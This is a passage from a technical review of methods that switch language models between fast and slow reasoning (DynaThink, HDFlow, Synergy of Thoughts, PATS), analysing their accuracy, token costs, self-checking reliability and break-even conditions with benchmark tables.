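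*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that accuracy within a question first rises with solution length and then falls, which could reconcile these results. Very short solutions leave out necessary reasoning, and very long ones tend to have gone wrong. Older models, which wrote a few lines, could be in the range where accuracy rises with length, and reasoning models mostly in the range where it falls. A test that always favours the fewest steps would then suit some models and harm others.

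Length can also be combined with voting without letting one short solution block the majority answer. Hassid and colleagues start several solutions in parallel, stop the rest once three have finished, and take the majority answer of those three. On the mathematics benchmarks, this consistently beat a vote among all the solutions for the same number of reasoning tokens.

### A slow mode that is only more sampling

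DynaThink's slow mode uses the same model and prompt as its fast mode but makes more attempts, without reasoning for longer in any one attempt or checking its work. The extra attempts help when the right answer is the model's most frequent one but has not yet won clearly, and they hurt when a wrong answer is more frequent. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a single attempt is right 40% of the time, a majority vote over three attempts is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote over 41 attempts is right only about 10% of the time.

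Pan and colleagues also tested one other kind of slow mode by combining DynaThink with SelfCheck, a method in which the model evaluates its own reasoning. On MathQA, accuracy stayed at about 72%, and the number of queries fell to a quarter of what SelfCheck used alone. This reduction was much larger than in the main experiments, probably because skipping the slow mode saves more queries when that mode uses many.

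Hybrid-reasoning models now offer a ready-made alternative. *DART* (2026) has such a model write two drafts with extended reasoning off. If their answers match, the method accepts the answer without a step test. Otherwise, it turns extended reasoning on and starts again. If the model gives its most common answer with probability p, both drafts will contain that answer with probability p², whether or not it is correct. An answer the model gives 90% of the time therefore passes 81% of the time, and one it gives 50% of the time passes 25% of the time.

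## HDFlow: answer fast, check, and redo slowly

DynaThink and DART need at least two solutions before they can accept an answer. A method needs only one if it can judge that solution some other way, and the simplest way is to ask the model to check its own work. In *HDFlow*, Yao, Mi and Yu (2024) combined such a check with a slow mode that splits the problem into parts and solves some of them by running code, instead of just sampling again. The team, from the Chinese company Tencent, wanted to avoid the single fixed mode of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that spent a few seconds thinking even when a user asked "How are you?"

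### One draft, one check and a fresh start

HDFlow first has the model write an ordinary chain of thought. The same model then checks this draft step by step for errors, inconsistencies and low-confidence steps. HDFlow returns the draft's answer if every step passes and switches to the slow mode otherwise.

HDFlow checks the draft step by step, but if the check fails, it replaces the whole solution. On the school-trip problem, the model might approve the division of 130 by 40 and reject the step that hires 3.25 buses. HDFlow would then discard the draft, including the correct division, and start again from the question. Its slow-mode prompts contain the problem but neither the draft nor the criticism of it, so the second attempt can't build on what the check found, but a wrong draft can't mislead it either. HDFlow is therefore a solution-level method, and a later comparison with step-level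 switching uses a solution-level baseline to represent it.

Yao and colleagues call the slow mode a dynamic workflow, because the model designs a new procedure for each problem. They illustrate it with a message in Morse code that reads "tea coffee sugar". The workflow has three stages:

1. **Reflection.** The model restates the problem, notes any constraints and divides the work into subtasks that follow in order and don't overlap. The prompt encourages it to include subtasks that a short program could handle. For the Morse message, it plans to build a table of codes, split the message into letters, translate them, join them into words and tidy the result.
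2. **Design.** The model assigns each subtask to an "expert". Most experts are the same model with a different prompt, but some write Python code, which HDFlow runs. Each expert's output becomes the next one's input. The Morse message gets five experts, one of which uses Python.
3. **Execution.** HDFlow runs the experts in sequence. If a program crashes, the expert receives the error message and repairs the code. The last expert gives the answer, and the model then judges whether it solves the problem. If not, HDFlow can try again with different subtasks or experts.

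This process is elaborate for a problem involving only three words of Morse code. The paper also prints a solution from o1-preview, which reached the same answer in one attempt after 12 seconds of thinking.

### Results with GPT-4-Turbo

Yao and colleagues tested HDFlow on a January 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo, so we can infer little about current models from the results. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a collection of 27 difficult tasks, mostly in language and logic. DeepMind Math contains computer-generated questions from 56 areas of mathematics. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4.

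| Benchmark | Always fast | Always slow | Hybrid | Share redone slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 77.8%, 351 tokens | 87.1%, 3,227 tokens | 87.8%, 1,299 tokens | 19% |
| MATH | 62.6%, 992 tokens | 67.6%, 5,694 tokens | 70.0%, 4,398 tokens | 42% |
| DeepMind Math | 53.4%, 581 tokens | 67.7%, 3,562 tokens | 59.6%, 1,742 tokens | 26% |
| Game of 24 | 9.3%, 387 tokens | 70.3%, 5,246 tokens | 72.0%, 4,983 tokens | 86% |
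| Average | 50.8%, 578 tokens | 73.2%, 4,432 tokens | 72.4%, 3,106 tokens | 43% |

On average, the hybrid was nearly as accurate as the slow mode and used 30% fewer tokens. According to the paper's abstract, the hybrid has the highest accuracy, which is true on three of the four benchmarks but not on average. Some of its wins are also narrow, such as the 1.7-point lead on the Game of 24, which amounts to five puzzles out of 300. On DeepMind Math, it lost by 8.1 points, or about 45 questions out of 560.

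The slow mode's advantage over the fast one depends heavily on the Game of 24. Without that benchmark, the average gap shrinks from 22.4 points to 9.5. The puzzle is also unusually easy for a program, which can quickly try every possible expression. Four numbers can go in 24 orders, with 64 choices of operations and five ways to place the brackets, so there are at most 7,680 expressions. The jump from 9% to 70% therefore probably comes more from running code than from deliberating. A fast mode with access to Python might have closed much of the gap with far fewer tokens, but Yao and colleagues did not include one.

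### When the hybrid saves computation

Suppose that a fast draft costs F tokens, the check V and a slow solution S, and that the method redoes a share p of the questions. Every question needs a draft and a check, and a share p also needs a slow solution, so the average cost is

F + V + pS.

Always using the slow mode costs S. The hybrid is cheaper only if

F + V < (1 − p)S.

In words, the drafts and checks must cost less than the slow solutions they make unnecessary.

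On BBH, HDFlow used 1,928 fewer tokens per question than the slow mode's 3,227, a saving of 60%. It redid only 19% of the questions, which avoided about 0.81 × 3,227 ≈ 2,610 slow tokens per question, but the draft and the check added back roughly 690. The draft took 351 of these, so the check used about as many tokens as the draft.

On the Game of 24, HDFlow redid 86% of the puzzles and saved only 5% of tokens. The fast mode solved just 9.3% of the puzzles, so a perfect checker would have sent the rest to the slow mode. Skipping the slow mode on the puzzles already solved would have saved about 490 tokens per puzzle, averaged over all puzzles, but the drafts used 387. Even a perfect checker that used no tokens would therefore have saved only about 2%. HDFlow saved more because it accepted some wrong answers. When the fast mode fails this often, it makes more sense to skip the draft and choose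 the slow mode from the question alone.

These estimates assume that a slow solution uses the same number of tokens for every question. If the questions that pass the check are easier than average, their slow solutions would probably have been shorter, so avoiding them saves fewer tokens than the average suggests. S in the condition should therefore be the average number of tokens the slow mode would use on the accepted questions. Token counts also don't measure delay. When a question fails the check, the user waits for the draft, the check and the whole workflow in turn.

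### How a lax checker lowers accuracy

The hybrid's accuracy is the sum of two kinds of right answer:

accuracy = a + pr,

where a is the share of all questions on which the method accepts a right fast answer, and r is the share of redone questions that the slow mode gets right. A wrong answer that passes the check adds nothing to either term, and the slow mode never gets a chance to correct it.

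The checker affects both a and p. If the fast mode is right with probability f, and the checker accepts a share t of right answers and a share e of wrong ones, then

a = ft and p = f(1 − t) + (1 − f)(1 − e).

Suppose the fast mode gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the slow mode can solve half of the other 40. A perfect checker sends those 40 to the slow mode, which gets 20 right, so accuracy is 80%. A lax checker that accepts all the right answers but also 28 of the wrong ones sends only 12 questions to the slow mode, which solves six, so accuracy drops to 66%. But the lax checker requires 12 slow solutions instead of 40, so it would look better if only tokens were measured.

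Rejecting a right answer usually does less harm to accuracy than accepting a wrong one. If the checker rejects ten right answers, the method generates ten unnecessary slow solutions, but most of those will probably be right too.

On DeepMind Math, HDFlow's checker accepted 74% of the drafts, although only 53.4% of answers were right in the separate fast run. If the hybrid's drafts were about as accurate, the checker accepted wrong answers to at least 20.6% of the questions, or 44% of those the fast mode got wrong. This probably explains why the hybrid scored 8.1 points lower overall than the slow mode there. The two differ only on accepted questions, so the slow mode would have done about 11 points better on those.

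By the same reasoning, at least a third of the Game of 24 answers that passed the check were wrong. A program can check these answers exactly, so a language model is an odd choice of checker. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to simplify the proposed expression and see whether it equals 24. HDFlow already ran Python in its slow mode and could also have used it for the check.

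On MATH, HDFlow redid some drafts that were already correct, since it accepted only 58% of drafts while 62.6% of fast answers were right. Its accuracy was still 2.4 points higher than the slow mode's. This can happen when the accepted drafts are more reliable than the slow mode would have been on the same questions, for example because an elaborate plan introduces mistakes into a simple problem.

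Redoing a question also gains little if the slow mode is hardly better at it. Yao and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on examples of HDFlow at work. On the intermediate algebra problems in MATH, the trained model redid 70% of its answers, but the hybrid scored only 17.3%, against 15.6% for the fast mode alone. Most of the rejected answers were probably wrong, but the slow mode alone scored only 16.3%.

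### How well models check themselves

Newer models are much better at finding mistakes in a chain of reasoning, but they vary widely. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians graded each of the 1,860 steps, and 29 models then graded the same steps. GPT-5 identified 78.7% of the wrong steps and approved 94.4% of the right ones. GPT-4.1, a successor to the model in HDFlow's experiments, identified only 14.1% of the wrong steps. It approved 98.2% of the right ones, mainly because it approved nearly every step.

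HDFlow redoes a solution if any step fails its check. When Pandit and colleagues applied this rule to their data, GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions and accepted 86% of the correct ones. The rule makes flawed solutions easier to catch, because the checker has to reject only one step, but each additional step adds a chance of a false alarm. If a checker approved each correct step 94% of the time, independently of the others, a correct nine-step solution would pass only 57% of the time. GPT-5 did better because its false alarms were not spread evenly across the solutions.

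More reasoning improved the checks. When gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, moved from low to high effort, its score rose from 61.5 to 74.6 on a scale that combines success on right and wrong steps. Taking a majority vote over several low-effort checks by the smaller gpt-oss model made almost no difference. The two formulas therefore conflict, because a longer check lets fewer wrong answers through but also raises V. A checker that reasons for as long as the slow mode removes any saving.

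The olympiad solutions came from three models, but HDFlow's model always checks its own work, which may be harder. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and compared models checking their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from models in other families. It measured the benefit as verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's ordinary accuracy. If 75% of accepted answers are right and the solver's accuracy is 60%, the gain is 15 points, roughly the improvement to expect if the solver retries until the checker accepts an answer. The checker's own accuracy would be misleading, because a checker that accepts everything from a solver with 90% accuracy is right 90% of the time but contributes nothing.

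Self-checking had the smallest gains of the three arrangements, and more accurate solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. One reason may be that reasoning models already check themselves as they go. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. If so, the mistakes left in a reasoning model's answer are mostly ones it has already missed. A separate self-check would then be most useful after a fast mode that writes little reasoning, and a model from another family would be a better checker for a reasoning model. The V in the cost formula has to include the second model's price per token.

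Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking a factual answer takes nearly the same knowledge as giving it.

Questions about images can have the same problem. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models about medical images and had each judge answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The team then had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, without naming the source. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had produced it. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because it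 made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time.

Medical images are an unfavourable case, since in a smaller comparison the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general benchmarks. But the remedy Jin and colleagues propose could apply more widely. Their method prompts the model for a rival answer, turns the difference between the two answers into a specific question about the image, and has the model answer that question without seeing either candidate. The model accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than with the best alternative that hid the original answer. For the school trip, the equivalent question would be whether three buses can carry 130 pupils, which is much harder to get wrong than whether the solution looks correct.

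A model may miss errors in its own solutions for reasons other than self-preference. In Pandit and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at finding mistakes in Gemini's solutions, so those mistakes may have been harder to see.

Even a useful self-check may not be worth running if another signal takes less computation. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested five small open models on multiple-choice questions and compared two kinds of confidence: the probability that the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct, and the probabilities it had already given to the options. Each was scored by how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On science questions, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.56 with option probabilities averaged over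 tokens and 0.89 with self-checking. On questions designed to expose common misconceptions, self-checking raised the same model's score only from 0.59 to 0.67, and lowered a DeepSeek reasoning model's score from 0.61 to 0.49. The total probability of each option, without averaging, was often the better signal and needed no second pass.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to check their own solutions did so much more accurately afterwards and also needed fewer tokens to solve problems. But a method that relies on this training is no longer training-free.

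Recent models can also be too strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. The programs rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. Writing such a program is different from rereading one's own chain of thought, so the same bias may not appear in a method like HDFlow. If it did, at similar rates, the method would redo at least 30% of the questions that its fast mode had answered correctly. Accuracy might hardly suffer, but most of the computation on easy questions would repeat work that was already right.

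## Synergy of Thoughts: small models propose each step, a large one intervenes

When a check fails, HDFlow discards the correct steps along with the wrong one. A method that checks each step before writing the next can keep the correct ones. *Synergy-of-Thoughts* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an early training-free method of this kind. Several small language models propose each step by default, and a large one rewrites it if their proposals score badly. The fast and slow modes therefore use models of different sizes, and the slow mode need not reason for longer.

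### How the models produce a step

The team tried two groups of small models, one open (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-13B and Yi-34B) and one commercial (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1 Pro). GPT-4 was the large model for both. Each step goes as follows:

1. Each small model proposes a next step.
2. Each comments on the others' proposals, then revises its own after reading the comments on it.
3. The small models score every revised proposal from 0 to 5, and the method averages the scores.
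4. If the best average is above a threshold, that proposal becomes the step.
5. Otherwise, the large model receives the best proposal and rewrites it, and the new version becomes the step.

The paper's text and worked examples make clear that a low score brings in the large model. Its equation mistakenly swaps the last two rules, so that a high score would bring it in.

The best average score determines whether the large model intervenes. DynaThink's voting would not work on many of these tasks, because two good essay outlines almost never match word for word. Even short answers can differ and both be correct. In one example from Shang and colleagues, two small models name David Seville as the man behind the Chipmunks, and the third names Ross Bagdasarian Sr., whose stage name was David Seville.

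The scoring can be strict. In the Game of 24, the sample judgements in the prompt give 5 to numbers that can certainly reach 24, 1 or 2 to numbers that might, and 0 to hopeless ones. If the small models follow these samples, a proposal's average passes the initial threshold of 3.5 only when at least two of the three models give it a 5 and none gives it a 0. In the paper's example with 6, 8, 9 and 11, the three first moves average 1, 2 and 1, so GPT-4 takes over. Yet one of those moves, 6 × 8 = 48, leads to the solution 48 ÷ (11 − 9) = 24.

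The threshold rises by 10% with each step the small models contribute, because a chain with more of their steps is more likely to contain a mistake. Suppose that, on the school-trip problem, the small models' division of 130 by 40 passes with a score of 4.6. The threshold then rises to 3.85. If the best proposal for the next step, hiring four buses, averages 3.7, it goes to the large model, although 3.7 would have been enough for a first step.

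The rising threshold also limits how many steps the small models can write, because scores stop at 5. If the increases compound, the threshold goes from 3.5 to 3.85, 4.24, 4.66 and then 5.12, which is above the maximum score, so the large model writes everything after four accepted steps.

But a higher threshold can't repair an earlier mistake, because the method never backtracks. If it had accepted 8 − 6 = 2 as the first move in the puzzle above, the remaining numbers would have been 2, 9 and 11, which can't make 24. The threshold is lowest at the first step, where a bad choice does the most damage in this game. *TrigReason* (2026), a later method that pairs a small and a large reasoning model, has the large one write the initial plan, because small models often start with the wrong approach.

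When GPT-4 intervenes, it starts from the best rejected proposal, whereas HDFlow's slow mode starts again from the question. On the trivia task, Synergy of Thoughts prompts GPT-4 to answer "directly without explanation". This keeps the intervention short, but GPT-4 may leave a plausible mistake in place.

### The break-even intervention rate

Shang and colleagues work out when the method costs less than having the large model write every step. Let K be the number of small models, C_I the cost of one small-model call, C_R the cost of one large-model call, and r the intervention rate, the share of steps that the large model rewrites. (The paper defines the two costs per worked example in the prompt and assumes one example.) For each step, the small models' work costs the equivalent of:

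- K calls for the first proposals
- K(K − 1) calls for the comments
- K(K − 1) calls for the revisions, since each model has K − 1 comments to read
- K(K − 1) calls for the scores

These add up to K + 3K(K − 1) = (3K − 2)K calls. The method needs them at every step and needs the large model at a share r of steps, so it saves money if

(3K − 2)K·C_I + r·C_R < C_R.

Dividing by C_R and rearranging gives

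r < 1 − (3K − 2)K·C_I/C_R.

This is HDFlow's condition again, with the small models' work in place of the draft and the check.

With three small models, each step takes 7 × 3 = 21 small-model calls. If a large-model call costs 60 times as much as a small-model call, those 21 calls cost 21/60 = 0.35 of a large-model call, so the method saves money when r, the share of steps the large model rewrites, is below 0.65. If the large model rewrites 40% of the steps, the average cost per step is 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75 of a large-model call, which is 25% less than using the large model throughout. At 80%, the method costs 15% more.

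The number of calls grows quickly with the number of small models. One model needs 1 call, two need 8, three need 21, four need 40 and five need 65. At a price ratio of 60, using five small models can't save money even if the large model never intervenes.

The formula slightly undercounts the scoring because it counts scores from only the other K − 1 models, while the method averages scores from all K. For a team of three, adding the three missing calls lowers the break-even rate in the example from 0.65 to 0.60. The formula also leaves out waiting time, although the small models have to propose, comment, revise and score in turn before the method can accept even an easy step.

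### Results against search and debate

Shang and colleagues compared Synergy of Thoughts with several methods for improving GPT-4's performance. Tree-of-thoughts search has the model generate several candidate next steps, rate them and explore the promising ones. In the debate method, three copies of GPT-4 argue for three rounds before a judgement. The table shows accuracy and API cost per run in dollars, with Synergy of Thoughts using the open small models. In the trivia task, a model answers five questions and writes a short passage that includes the answers.

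| Task | One GPT-4 chain of thought | Tree-of-thoughts search | Debate | Synergy of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 4%, $0.87 | 64%, $23.37 | 22%, $28.09 | 73%, $13.14 |
| GSM8K | 87.8%, $9.58 | 91.8%, $25.53 | 89.3%, $43.68 | 93.4%, $12.91 |
| Logic grid puzzles | 65.8%, $6.72 | 66.1%, $38.66 | 66.8%, $45.00 | 69.9%, $11.58 |
| Trivia writing | 67.1%, $3.37 | 76.8%, $27.32 | 77.4%, $17.00 | 82.2%, $2.96 |

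The method was more accurate than search and debate on all four tasks and cost at least 44% less. With the commercial small models, it did slightly better for a little more money, reaching 76% on the Game of 24 for $14.42 and 94.0% on GSM8K for $13.14.

The other two tasks are open-ended, so a language model compared the texts, with 50% meaning a tie. Synergy of Thoughts scored 65.2% against search on writing a passage around given words, and cost $7.94 compared with $58.52 for search. It scored 60.8% against search on general questions, such as how to develop critical thinking, and cost $6.23 compared with $19.44. Its narrowest win was 55.2% against debate on the general questions.

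The 38–75% cost saving that the paper reports is relative to the next most accurate method on each task, which was always expensive. Compared with a single GPT-4 chain of thought, Synergy of Thoughts cost more on five of the six tasks, including 15 times as much on the Game of 24. On GSM8K, it cost 35% more and was 5.6 points more accurate. On the trivia task, the only one where it cost less, it was 12% cheaper and 15 points more accurate.

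Part of the saving comes from prices rather than from reduced computation. On the three tasks with fixed answers, Synergy of Thoughts cost on average 42.6% less than the best competing method, but its estimated computation was only 30% lower.

### How often the large model intervened

With the open team, GPT-4 rewrote between 33% of steps (on the Game of 24) and 57% (on the passages with given words). Shang and colleagues calculate that the method saves money with this team if GPT-4 rewrites fewer than 86.3% of steps. By the formula, the method should have cut the cost roughly in half on GSM8K, where GPT-4 rewrote 35% of steps.

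Yet the GSM8K run cost more than a single GPT-4 chain, probably because the formula assumes a separate large-model call for every step, whereas an ordinary chain of thought contains all the steps in one call. The break-even rate therefore shows only whether small models make a step-by-step procedure cheaper, not whether that procedure is cheaper than asking the large model once.

The commercial team's observed rates of 23–53% were below its limit of 57.2%, but this margin depended on PaLM 2 being free at the time. If PaLM 2 had cost as much as Gemini 1 Pro, the limit would have been about 42%, and the observed rate would have reached or exceeded it on four of the six tasks. Three copies of GPT-3.5 would have needed a rate below 18%, but the observed rates were 24–56%.

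The threshold gives some control over the rate, from 0, where the small models write everything, to 5, where the large model does. Shang and colleagues tried seven values and found that accuracy improved much more slowly above 3.5, so they started there. They tuned the threshold on tasks that also appear in their results, so a new task might need a different value.

### What counts as a step

The experimenters fix the number of steps in advance and write a prompt for each. In the Game of 24, a step is one arithmetic operation. The three open-ended tasks have two steps each. For the general questions, the models write an outline and then the full answer. For trivia, they answer the questions and then write the passage. For the passages with given words, they group the words and then write the passage. The second step contains the entire finished text, so the method comes close to solution-level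 switching with an extra check on the plan. With two steps, the threshold can also rise only once before the end, from 3.5 to 3.85.

Reasoning models write long chains of thought without predefined steps. *ConfSpec* (2026) ends a step at each blank line. *Speculative Thinking* (2025) lets the small model write one more sentence after a line break. If that sentence affirms or reconsiders the reasoning, the large model takes over for a fixed number of tokens. Line breaks are easy to detect, but a paragraph may contain several inferences or none.

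Making 21 calls per step would take a lot of compute if the steps were short, and later methods mostly use one small model and a simpler check. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes SpecReason (2025), in which the large model scores each of the small model's steps from 1 to 10. *SSR* (2025) reports that SpecReason ran 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast and improved accuracy by up to 9.9%. The large model still has to process every step, although it processes text much faster than it generates it.

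Several methods avoid even that. *TrigReason* calls the large model only for the initial plan and when the small one shows extreme overconfidence or gets stuck in a loop. It matched SpecReason's accuracy while leaving 1.7 to 4.8 times as many steps to the small model. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) describes a check that needs no scoring prompt. The check accepts a step if its tokens have high probability and the model's attention connects them to the question or to earlier accepted steps. In *MentorCollab* (2026), the large model gives only brief hints so that the small one doesn't imitate its long-winded style.

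### When small models approve a wrong step

The method never compares the proposals with one another, even though Shang and colleagues describe low scores as a conflict between intuitions. Three different proposals can all score well. The scores depend on approval by a few small models, which have just read one another's comments, and three of them can approve the same mistake.

Using different models to propose steps helps. On the Game of 24, the mixed team of open models solved 73% of the puzzles, while teams of three copies of the same model solved 61–67%. The mixed teams also had the lowest intervention rate on every task. Agreement among three different models is probably better evidence for a proposal than agreement among three copies of the model that produced it.

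Different models still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. This was more common for models with the same developer, the same architecture or similar sizes, and for more accurate models. The three open small models in Synergy of Thoughts come from different developers, but Google made two of the three commercial ones, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1 Pro. Errors might also be less independent in a team where every model is strong.

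In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that all 67 models studied failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems. No method that only picks one of their answers can solve those problems. A large model that rewrites a step could, but only if the small models' scores trigger its intervention.

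Agreement may be more useful for deciding where to use computation than for deciding what to trust. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family to hard science and mathematics questions. Stopping once the samples agreed would have cut the number of samples by 60% without adding errors. But on the science questions, sending cases with low agreement to more expensive models gave at most 36% accuracy, while using the mid-sized model for every question gave 40%. The largest model scored 33% by itself, so passing difficult questions up to it didn't help. Synergy of Thoughts likewise needs a large model that is better at the steps that are hard for the small ones.

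### How falling prices change the calculation

The break-even rate depends on the ratio between the two prices, so a price cut can make the method more or less attractive. In 2024, GPT-4 cost about 150 times as much per token as the average of the three open models. The gap between one developer's models can be far smaller. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol launched in June 2026 at five times the price of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. At that ratio, 21 small-model calls cost as much as 4.2 large ones, so using three small models could never save money. A month later, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, which raised the ratio to 25.

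Both models' successors were cheaper, but the ratio fell to 20 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The gaps are much larger with the most capable models. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (Constellation Research, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*), and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The table applies the formula to these prices, assuming three small models and calls of equal length.

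| Small and large model | Price ratio | Saves money if r is below |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, June 2026 | 5 | never |
| The same, after the July price cut | 25 | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna and Sol | 20 | never |
| GPT-6 Luna and Claude Fable 5.2 | 80 | 74% |
| GPT-6 Luna and Astra | 100 | 79% |

A single small model that scores its own proposal needs only two calls, so it would save money at a price ratio of 20 if r stayed below 90%. But in the 2024 experiments, the method did worse with one small model than with several. With a single open model, it solved 55–60% of the Game of 24 puzzles.

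The formula also leaves out the price of rereading. Each new call includes the question and the steps so far, and providers charge less for text that the same model has recently processed and cached. OpenAI's launch terms for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, give a 90% discount on cached text. A large model that writes every step gets the discount on nearly all of its earlier work, but one that intervenes occasionally gets no discount on what the small models have written since its last call.

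*Dynamic Mixed-Precision Routing for Efficient Multi-step LLM Interaction* (2026) estimates this overhead for AI agents that work through a task in many steps. Compared with using one model throughout, switching between two models added 7.5–18% to the time spent reading if each kept its own cache, and 31–54% if the new model had to reread everything at each switch. However, in a simulation of agents that use software tools, *Switchcraft* (2026) found that staying with one model to protect its cache raised costs by 7.3% with similar accuracy, because an expensive model with a cache can cost more than a cheap one without.

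## PATS: changing the width of the search at each step

Synergy of Thoughts slows down by bringing in a larger model. *PATS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same model throughout and has it write more candidates for difficult steps. Its modes differ only in search width, the number of candidate next steps the model writes before the method chooses one. PATS switches between widths of two, four and eight, guided by scores from a process reward model (PRM).

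### How PRM-guided search works

Beam search keeps several partial solutions at once, extends each of them in several ways and retains the ones with the highest scores. PATS uses the simplest version, which keeps a single solution:

1. The model writes w candidates for the next step.
2. The PRM gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1.
3. The method adds the candidate with the highest score to the solution and discards the others.
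4. It repeats this until the solution reaches a final answer.

A wider search gives the model more chances to write a good step. If each candidate is good with probability q, independently of the others, at least one of w candidates is good with probability 1 − (1 − q)^w. Suppose that, on the school-trip problem, the model rounds 3.25 up to four buses 30% of the time. The chance of at least one correct step is then 51% with two candidates, 76% with four and 94% with eight. If the model rounds up 90% of the time, two candidates already give a 99% chance, and six more add almost nothing. If it rounds up only 2% of the time, eight candidates give a 15% chance. Extra width is therefore most useful on moderately difficult steps, provided that the PRM identifies the good candidate.

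### The switching rule

PATS calls two candidates the simple mode, four the medium mode and eight the complex mode. It starts in complex mode, and the score of each chosen step determines what happens next:

- **0.85 or more:** the next step uses the next simpler mode, or stays in simple mode.
- **From 0.75 to just under 0.85:** the mode stays the same.
- **Below 0.75:** the next step uses complex mode, whatever the current mode is.
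- **Below 0.4:** the method first discards the step and writes it again with eight candidates. It redoes each step at most once, so it can't get stuck on a step the model is unable to solve.

The table follows a solution with six steps.

| Step | Candidates | Best score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.92 | Move to medium |
| 2 | 4 | 0.88 | Move to simple |
| 3 | 2 | 0.80 | Stay in simple |
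| 4 | 2 | 0.35 | Redo the step in complex |
| 4, redone | 8 | 0.78 | Stay in complex |
| 5 | 8 | 0.90 | Move to medium |
| 6 | 4 | any score of 0.4 or more | Finish |

The model writes 36 candidates in total. Six steps would take 48 candidates at a constant width of eight, and 12 at a constant width of two.

PATS needs two high scores to move from complex to simple mode, but only one low score to move back. A step that scores between 0.4 and 0.75 triggers a wider search, but the search applies only to the next step, and the doubtful step stays. If the PRM gave 0.5 to the line about hiring 3.25 buses, PATS would keep that line and write eight continuations of it. One of them might correct the mistake, but PATS would not redo the line itself.

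### Results with a 7-billion-parameter model

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from 2024 that is not a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the PRM. Wang and colleagues tested on five mathematics benchmarks, including AMC23 and AIME24, which come from American school competitions and contain only 40 and 30 problems respectively. The averages give each benchmark the same weight. In the random baseline, the first step has eight candidates and every later step has two, four or eight with equal probability.

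| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva Math | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 55.5% | 1,354 | 93.8% | 76.2% | 38.2% | 52.5% | 16.7% |
| Always 4 | 58.4% | 2,618 | 94.4% | 80.2% | 43.0% | 57.5% | 16.7% |
| Always 8 | 61.6% | 5,071 | 94.9% | 81.0% | 44.5% | 67.5% | 20.0% |
| Random | 56.4% | 3,648 | 94.3% | 79.0% | 43.0% | 52.5% | 13.3% |
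| PATS | 61.3% | 2,808 | 94.8% | 80.6% | 43.0% | 65.0% | 23.3% |

PATS came within 0.3 points of the widest search while using 55% of its tokens. It was also 4.9 points more accurate than random switching and used 23% fewer tokens, which suggests that the PRM's scores carry useful information about where to search. (It also beat a solution-level baseline built from the same three widths.)

The two small benchmarks strongly affect these averages. One AIME24 problem changes the average by two-thirds of a point, and one AMC23 problem by half a point. PATS's three-point lead over the constant width of four comes almost entirely from solving three more AMC23 problems and two more AIME24 problems. On the other three benchmarks, its accuracy was within 0.4 points of the constant width of four, and it used 6–21% fewer tokens. That saving is useful but much smaller than the one in the headline comparison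 with a width of eight. On these three benchmarks, a width of eight used nearly twice as many tokens as a width of four and gained at most 1.5 points.

### Where to start and when to redo a step

Wang and colleagues also changed parts of the rule one at a time. For the two versions with a different starting mode, the averages below are calculated from the published results for each benchmark.

| Version | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AMC23 | AIME24 |
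|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in simple mode | 59.4% | 2,046 | 62.5% | 16.7% |
| Start in medium mode | 60.1% | 2,618 | 65.0% | 16.7% |
| Never redo a step | 55.9% | 2,363 | 47.5% | 16.7% |
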